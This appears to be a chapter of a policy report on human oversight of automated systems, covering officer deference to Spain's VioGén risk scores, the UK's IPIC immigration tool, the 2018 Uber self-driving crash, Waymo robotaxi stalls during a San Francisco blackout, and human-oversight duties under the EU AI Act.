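Very different situations produce the same rate. The following figures are invented, for 1,000 assessments.

| | Accurate system, alert officers | Weaker system, deferential officers |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that are too low | 50 | 200 |
| Of these, raised by officers | 50 | 40 |
| Adequate levels raised unnecessarily | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 20% |
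| Women left at too low a level | 0 | 160 |

In the second situation, the officers may believe the software, or they may disagree with it but think a change would create too much work for them or their colleagues. Raising a level from low to medium commits colleagues to patrols, and raising it to extreme commits them to permanent protection. If the officers on the case can't provide the required measures, they must inform whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system. An officer near the end of a shift could see the danger and still leave the level alone. Eticas writes in a text in the AI Incident Database that officers raise the level less often when they feel overworked. They may be avoiding the extra work, or they may be tired and have stopped thinking about the case.

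As with Michigan's fraud findings, reassessing a random sample of cases would show how many risk levels are wrong. Specialists would have to talk to the women without seeing the computed level, because the answers on the form may be wrong too. More than 80 per cent of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer in a state of shock. Eticas found these women through a network of survivors and does not present them as a representative sample.

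Researchers could measure deference with invented cases. All officers would read the same file, containing a danger sign that the form does not cover, but the software would show "low" to half of them and "medium" to the rest. If officers judged independently, both groups would choose similar final levels. Because the rules forbid lowering a level, the researchers would also have to ask each officer what level they would choose if lowering were allowed. A large gap between the two groups' answers to that question would be good evidence of deference.

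If officers privately thought the risk was higher than the level they entered, the likely cause would be the work involved in changing the score. The ministry could test this by making changes easier at some police stations, or by giving some stations more staff for protection, and comparing override rates. It could also check the logs for answers that officers changed after seeing the first result.

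The ministry already has some of the material it needs to review officers' decisions to accept a computed risk level. After a killing or attempted killing, a specialist police unit must add a report on the case to the system. Reviewers could compare these reports with what the officers knew when they accepted the level. They should also review similar cases that ended without violence. They should judge every case without knowing its outcome, because almost any earlier sign looks like a warning once a reviewer knows that someone died.

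### Accepting and rejecting at the UK Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next case or action for immigration enforcement staff to consider. Unlike a VioGén score, an IPIC recommendation has no effect until an official accepts it and enters the action in another system, so this is review before action. But IPIC raises the same question about the effort needed to disagree, because officials reportedly had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

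Asian Lite (2024) reports that, according to the department's training manuals, an official who accepts a recommendation clicks one button, confirms that the case is up to date on other systems and does not have to give an explanation. Privacy International, a campaign group, attached redacted versions of several manuals to its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

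The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for IPIC documents, confirms part of this account. It quotes the department's description of the tool, which says that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that accepting one does not by itself trigger the action. The notice leaves unclear whether only rejections need an explanation, so that point relies on the press account of the manuals.

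In the same notice, the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations and that the department encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. It says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it checks a random sample of data from each rule once a year. It also says a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. The regulator accepted this description, but the dispute was about whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not how carefully officials review recommendations. According to Asian Lite, the department declined to comment when asked whether the unequal explanations favoured acceptance.

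Asking officials why they reject recommendations can show which rules work badly. But if only rejections need a reason, an official who is unsure can save effort by accepting. CSG's proposal to require a manager's approval for disagreements in Michigan would have favoured accepting even more strongly. At the Home Office, accepting also takes work because the official has to update other systems, so both routes would have to be timed to find out which is quicker overall.

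The department could require officers to give a short reason whether they accept or change the score, much as Pesapane tells radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI, whichever view prevails. Officers would soon copy the same phrases for routine acceptances, so it may be better to require reasons for only a random sample of those.

Making one choice harder than the other can be justified. VioGén does not let officers make the change that would reduce a woman's protection, which is the more dangerous mistake. At the Home Office, officials must do extra work to stop a recommended step, even when that step could harm the migrant. Privacy International complains that the department still refuses to state explicitly which actions and decisions the recommendations cover. The department argues that more detail would help people evade immigration controls. Without that detail, outsiders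 cannot judge how much harm a wrongly accepted recommendation might do. The regulator does not appear to have ruled on the 2025 complaint yet.

### What an officer needs in order to override

An override works only if the person using it has the authority to make a change that matters. The protocol lets Spanish officers raise a risk level without a manager's approval, but a higher level protects nobody if the station has no one to send on patrol. It is also unclear whether officers may raise the level when the form records a danger but gives it too little weight. A rule allowing them to raise it for any reason they can state would settle this.

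Officers also need information that the software lacks, and guidance on when that information should change the result. The officer who takes the report can question the woman and witnesses, and may have seen the scene, whereas Michigan's investigators often had no such independent evidence. But Eticas argues that officers in Spain lack clear instructions on when to intervene, so a woman's risk level may depend on who takes her report.

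Using the override should not count against the officer. Even without formal sanctions, an officer who raises a risk level creates work for colleagues and may have to defend the decision, while one who keeps a low level can cite the software's score if the woman is later attacked. Supervisors can reduce this imbalance by reviewing both kinds of decision and accepting that some raised levels will prove unnecessary.

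Finally, the officer needs time to gather facts and act on them. The police must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the station, and can then correct it for up to 72 hours. Someone who has to override a moving car may have only seconds, but 72 hours is long enough to call a witness or check a record if the officer isn't busy with other cases.

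## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take control if the software made a dangerous mistake. She had only a few seconds to step in. This was an override by the default test, because the car kept driving itself unless she intervened.

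The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and camera footage to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit street as Herzberg pushed her bicycle across at a point with no crossing. About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

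| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", either stationary or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
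| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; predicts a collision for the first time and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds a warning and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken the wheel | Steers left at 39 mph |

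The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the driver that the delay had started. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

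The Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

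### Notice, understand, act

To override a machine in time, a person has to notice the problem, understand it and act, and the action itself needs time to work. If T is the time from when the hazard becomes visible until the harm occurs, and b is how long before the harm the brakes must be on, the override succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ T − b

Herzberg was in clear view 5.6 seconds before impact. But the car was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane, so an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond.

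This estimate is cautious because it puts the deadline for braking about 2 seconds before impact, roughly the time the car needed to stop. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed in the same time, so full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact would, in theory, have been just enough.

Vasquez looked up about 1 second before impact, too late for even an instant response to stop the car. She turned the wheel about a second later and braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up, when the car had already hit Herzberg. If the system had sounded its warning as soon as it predicted the collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a driver with the same reaction time would still have braked too late. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, early enough for the same driver to slow the car considerably but not stop it. These estimates are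 rough because they rely on one driver's reaction on one night, and a driver with a foot hovering over the brake, as Uber required, might have braked faster.

Even an attentive driver who first saw Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact and took 1.7 seconds to brake would have braked only about 1.1 seconds before the last possible moment. A slightly longer glance away from the road at the wrong time would have used up that margin. Drivers could not avoid some glances, because Uber's procedures also required them to record unusual events on a tablet.

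Vasquez could have stopped the car. Braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob would have switched the system off at once. But these controls shortened only the last of the three steps, and she had not reached the first. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm had sounded because the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That was fallback, and it worked because the alarm alerted her when she needed to act, whereas an override depends on the driver noticing the danger unprompted.

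### Why people stop watching

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why jobs like this one go badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot reliably monitor for rare faults, so an automatic audible alarm has to do it. But then someone must notice if the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment closely once it has worked well for a long time.

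A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert would also be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the computer. The job is also contradictory, because designers automate a task when the computer does it better, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly.

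Bainbridge thought that failures developing within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. Uber did nearly the opposite by delaying automatic braking for a second and relying on the driver.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but the NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of ordinary cars with driver assistance, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. These findings show that the problem also occurs on the road, but not how quickly attention fades in today's cars.

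Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. Looking down repeatedly without incident would have made it seem safer each time. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

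However, declining vigilance over the half-hour drive does not fully explain the driver's distraction. Records show that her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car entered public roads, so her attention was divided from the start. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is plausible if the habit formed over dozens of earlier, uneventful laps.

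Responses to Bainbridge's problem often focus on controlling the human. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the field in general, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, when it is also an asset they need. It was both in Tempe, where the car needed a safety driver because a person can recognise a pedestrian whom the software has misclassified, but the driver could also look at a phone.

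### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal liability, found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

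Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, report that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Hers was the only criminal conviction, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, the company quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Arizona also suspended its permission to test in the state. Chiodo and colleagues, who class the safety-driver arrangement as trivial monitoring, therefore overstate the case when they write that the law did not hold Uber accountable in any way.

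In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this pattern is common. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's earlier examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, although the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know.

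Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and the charge, and was concerned with public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. In Tempe, news coverage turned towards the driver after the release of video from inside the car, and within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. One detail in the NTSB's report supports Elish's account. The driving system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip and held back its brakes as Uber had designed it to, so the driver's mistake was the easiest one to see.

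The counterargument is that Vasquez breached a clear duty. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching video. She had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Her task was simpler than that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread a confusing control room, because she only had to watch the road. The law journal article questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but a driver who kept watching, as her duty required, would have had a few seconds to react.

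Her lawyers disputed part of this account. According to Fox News, they said that while the show played, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber employees used. If so, her work contributed to the distraction. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data did not support that. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided what she was looking at.

Chiodo and colleagues argue against scapegoating but make an exception for people who are seriously negligent, while holding that designers must still provide safeguards against such behaviour. That seems right for Vasquez, whose breach is a good reason to hold her responsible but does not reduce Uber's responsibility. The company had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, even though it usually checked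 only after someone had reported a possible violation. It therefore knew that drivers used their phones, and about five months before the crash it had removed the second employee from the car, who could have seen Vasquez using hers. Elish is persuasive about how unequally the consequences fell, but she does not show that Vasquez was blameless.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At 25 mph, the car in Tempe would have taken about 6.6 seconds instead of 3.9 to cover the last straight stretch, and its stopping distance would have been about a third as long.

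Uber made several changes that made the driver's attention less critical. It left Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and let its own system brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than 4 seconds before the time of the original impact.

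Uber also put a second employee back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two, which is still four times Bainbridge's half hour. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Such monitoring is more useful for breaking a habit of looking away than for interrupting a single glance. A chime during the last glance might have come too late to save Herzberg, since there were only several seconds in which to act, but the system would have caught the 26.5-second look one lap earlier, and probably similar behaviour on earlier shifts.

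Three of the NTSB's six recommendations concerned drivers' attention. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to evaluate companies' safety plans for testing, including whether the companies monitor drivers adequately. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing driver inattention before testing, and asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber only to finish setting up a general safety management system. None of the six recommendations specified how long a safety driver may look away from the road.

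## Robotaxis that hand over to remote staff

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no one on board can override it as Uber's safety driver could. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on fallback instead. Its cars contact remote staff when the software cannot determine with confidence what to do. This works as long as few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than the staff could keep up with.

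### From a doubt to a safe stop

Fallback begins when the software detects a situation it may not be able to handle. If it misses the problem, the car drives on and nobody learns that it needed a person. The software can also detect a problem that does not exist. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes a 2021 crash of a test car run by the company Pony.AI. The software wrongly treated a harmless rounding error as evidence that the car was in the wrong place. The driving system switched itself off, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

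Next, the car has to reach a person. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the software keeps driving. A request can fail if the connection is down or every assistant is busy. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, though Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests.

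If help is late, the car must reach a safe state, usually by stopping. How safe that is depends on where it stops, since a robotaxi that stops across a junction instead of at the kerb may block a fire engine. Moving again can be more dangerous than staying still. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

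Finally, a remote assistant decides what the car should do, or someone goes to the car and drives it away. The assistant may misjudge a scene they have only just seen, or confirm a crossing without looking closely after confirming many easy ones.

If the remote staff member does nothing, the car waits and holds up everyone behind it. By contrast, when a bank's system hands over a loan file, the delay mostly affects the applicant.

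### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may still ask an assistant to confirm that it can cross, and then waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut began, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

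More detail came out at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Waymo first treated the number of stopped cars as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would admit only to a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the figures in a filing. The city's transport agency responded with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

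| Time | Waymo's account | City records |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals; cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 | | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car |
| About 3:00 | Starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's emergency hotline |
| About 5:00 | Requests rise far above normal | |
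| 5:14 to 5:55 | | A stopped Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 | Suspends the service and speeds up the recall | A caller asks again when someone will come to move the car that blocked the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | | Reports of obstructions peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a city authority's summary of a hearing in March 2026, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63.

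Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. But the 96 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted, and a two-minute wait counts the same as a forty-minute one.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to report everything, but it also says the cars' effect is hard to separate from the power cut's.

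The two accounts differ on when the trouble started, but both could be right, because the car at the substation may have stopped for some reason other than a dark traffic signal. They also differ on how many cars emergency crews had to move. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city had records of at least four, so the company may not have known what was happening to all its cars.

The hotline was a second fallback, for emergency services that needed a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, so both fallbacks failed for the same reason. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

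Waymo described the power cut as a novel challenge, and its scale may have been new, but the hotline had failed before. In June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called the December event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

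### When every car asks at once

Suppose an operator has 3,000 cars and 50 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. They can answer 100 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a request every 50 minutes on average, which makes 60 requests a minute across the fleet. Because the cars send requests at unrelated moments, the number stays between about 45 and 75 in most minutes, and the staff have time to spare.

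Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes. The staff receive 300 requests a minute but can answer only 100, so at first the queue grows by about 200 cars a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. It stops when 2,000 cars are waiting, because the 1,000 still moving send 100 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. By then a car waits 20 minutes for a reply. If the lights came back at that point, the staff would need about 35 minutes to clear the queue.

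The operator could have prevented the queue by having 150 assistants instead of 50, keeping only 1,000 cars on the road, or designing the cars to request help a third as often. Each measure works best before a queue forms. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged and let passengers finish their trips, so some cars still had to cross dark junctions.

Waymo's actual numbers are harder to explain. The Voice of San Francisco reports that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. Even if half of the 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour and each had prompted a request, Waymo would have received only about 58 a minute. Perhaps replies took much longer than 30 seconds, few of the 70 were on duty for San Francisco, or cars sent several requests at one junction. Waymo declined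 to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has per operating car, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Answering a request also does not always free the car. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a remote assistant clears a car at the back of such a jam to move, it stays stuck until someone clears the one in front. This is hard to manage if the system treats every car as a separate case.

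### What changed in 2026

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when remote assistance requests about dark traffic lights jump. It can also mark a region as having no power, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to a Waymo director quoted by Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. These measures cost less than keeping a large reserve of staff, and they would probably have prevented much of the December backlog. But an earthquake or a flood would create other situations that the software can't confidently handle, and the cars might all send requests again. SFMTA wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in joint exercises.

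In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet when safety requires it. The 30-second rule would have spared the dispatchers their time on hold, but it does not cover moving the car or answering the cars' own requests for help.

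Companies must also report each "immobilization", a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, either in person or remotely. More than 96 per cent of the December stops would not meet that definition, however long they lasted. The CPUC's count of stops over two minutes does include them, but Waymo still claims that the figures in its quarterly reports are confidential.

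Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees the power cut as a reason to regulate remote assistance. The CPUC has not taken this up so far in its current proceeding. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, covers topics such as permits, exemptions and airports, and has no section on stoppages or remote staffing.

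### Ten seconds on the motorway

A private car with automated lane keeping has a driver on board, so it never has to queue for help, but the driver has very little time to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that separate opposing traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. While the system is on, the driver may use the car's built-in screen for things other than driving.

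When the driver must take over again, the system issues a "transition demand", a visible signal combined with a sound or a vibration, and switches off whatever the driver was watching. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds.

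If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this, unless something has failed severely. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres during a 10-second wait for the driver, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. Unless it slows down during the wait, it needs more than half a kilometre and about 19 seconds to stop. If the system detects an obstacle too late to stop this way, it has to brake harder or steer around the obstacle without waiting for the driver.

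The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to respond. The car must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, after 15 seconds, ask them to take over. Uber's car in Tempe had no such check. But blinking shows only that a driver is awake, and a driver who looks up from a film still has to work out what the traffic is doing.

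In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a companion set of global rules that also provides for monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. The regulation had not yet entered into force at the end of July, when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text.

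Reporting of this kind would help only if it covered stops like those in San Francisco. In April 2026 the engineering association SAE pointed out that the draft required manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach a safe state when it needed to, but not one that reached a safe state in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, 2026). A robotaxi that came to a controlled stop in front of an ambulance could therefore go unreported.

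### Unusual cases that look ordinary to the system

Regulation 157 requires the system to "recognise all situations" in which the driver must take over, and the manufacturer must declare these types of situation. But the EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that systems will hand over unusual cases by themselves, because real conditions include events that nobody foresaw in design or testing. It recommends that systems check before they act whether the conditions for a reliable result are met, and stop or change course if they are not.

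Such checks help when the system can measure its uncertainty, but not when it makes an error with high confidence, because nothing then triggers a request for help. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. It passes the 300 with the lowest confidence to staff, and these include 60 of the wrong ones. Even if staff corrected all 60, the other 40 would take effect without anyone seeing them, and more or better-trained staff would not change that. Handing over 1,000 cases might catch 80 errors, but it would more than triple the staff's work and still miss 20. The bank's fallback misses the applicant whose file shows a repaid debt in the same way. To find such errors, an organisation has to check a sample of the decisions that the system did not hand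 over.

Waymo's fix for power cuts involves the same trade-off. A car that no longer requests confirmation at dark junctions cannot get stuck waiting for it, but nobody can stop the car from crossing at the wrong moment. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars handle these junctions well, although the figure does not separate crossings that an assistant confirmed from those the cars made alone. Waymo should therefore check how safely its cars cross without confirmation, as well as how many requests it has avoided.

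### Keeping people ready

Waymo opposes a fixed response time for passenger support, partly because it expects its staffing needs to change as its cars learn to handle harder problems alone. That is reasonable for an ordinary day, but an operator that cuts staff as requests fall will have fewer people available when every car needs help at once. Those staff will also have had less practice, and the remaining requests will be harder because the software already handles the easy ones.

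This is Bainbridge's irony of automation again, which applies to any organisation that uses fallback. A bank whose system decides almost every loan may eventually have few officers who can assess an ordinary application from scratch. If the system goes down for a week, those officers have to process all the files, including kinds they have not handled for years. Drivers whose cars drive themselves on the motorway lose practice too, and the car is most likely to hand over in bad weather or at roadworks, when driving is hardest.

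California requires remote assistants to have a driving licence, training and certification. These qualifications show that assistants could once do the job, but not how recently they handled a difficult case. To keep those skills current, employers would have to give staff regular practice on such cases, and banks could have officers decide some ordinary files without the system. A robotaxi operator could also rehearse a surge by sending its staff several hundred simulated requests at once and measuring the longest wait as well as the average.

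Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, wants Waymo to be able to call on many more staff in an emergency. Those extra staff would need the same practice as the regular staff, or they would see a dark junction through a robotaxi's cameras for the first time during a blackout. An operator that can't keep enough staff trained should run fewer cars, or take cars off the road as soon as requests for help start to rise.

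## What EU, UK and California law ask of the human

Data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California favour review before action, because the special rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person genuinely decides before an output takes effect. The EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure that people can oversee high-risk systems but, with one exception, lets the companies choose the pattern.

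### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications or scores borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Article 14(3) requires the oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a recruitment tool, the provider might build a screen that explains each low score and tell the employer to have a recruiter read every rejection.

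Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. The Act does not link these abilities to particular patterns, but most fit one pattern better than the others.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Closest pattern |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Any |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Any, but above all review before action |
| Interpret the output correctly | Any |
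| Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | Review before action |
| Override the output | Override |
| Reverse the output | Review after action |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Override, though fallback needs a safe state too |

The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the general duty does not require a particular pattern. An employer could comply by having a recruiter approve each rejection before the system sends it or, if the risks allowed it, check rejections the day after they are sent. Article 14 does not specify what should happen if the human does nothing.

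An overseer who is able to intervene may also fail to do so in time. The driver of Uber's test car had the kind of control the last row describes but was not watching the road. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) should rule out arrangements that depend on an overseer who is unlikely to notice the problem. However, the Act sets no minimum share of problems that overseers must catch, and it requires only that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

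The list could affect existing systems such as Spain's VioGén. The Act treats police software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, so it may cover VioGén if a fixed sum of weights counts as AI. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output "in any particular situation", but Spanish officers may raise a risk level but not lower it. The ministry could reasonably argue that this one-way override is proportionate, and the words "as appropriate" leave room for that argument.

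Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Even if the provider supplies a good override button, only the employer can give a recruiter time to read the file and permission to press the button without asking a manager.

### Two people for a biometric match

The exception is Article 14(5), which requires review before action for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a football club's cameras identify a visitor as a banned fan, the club may not turn him away on the basis of the match alone.

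The recital on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for it. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The second person adds more if they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of false matches get past both, but if the second reviewer always follows the first, 20 per cent do. The word "separately" suggests independent judgment, but the article does not forbid showing the second reviewer the first one's answer.

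The two-person rule also has a wide exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest, so the exemption may remove the second check where an error would do the most harm.

### Later dates and a missing standard

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and biometrics. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

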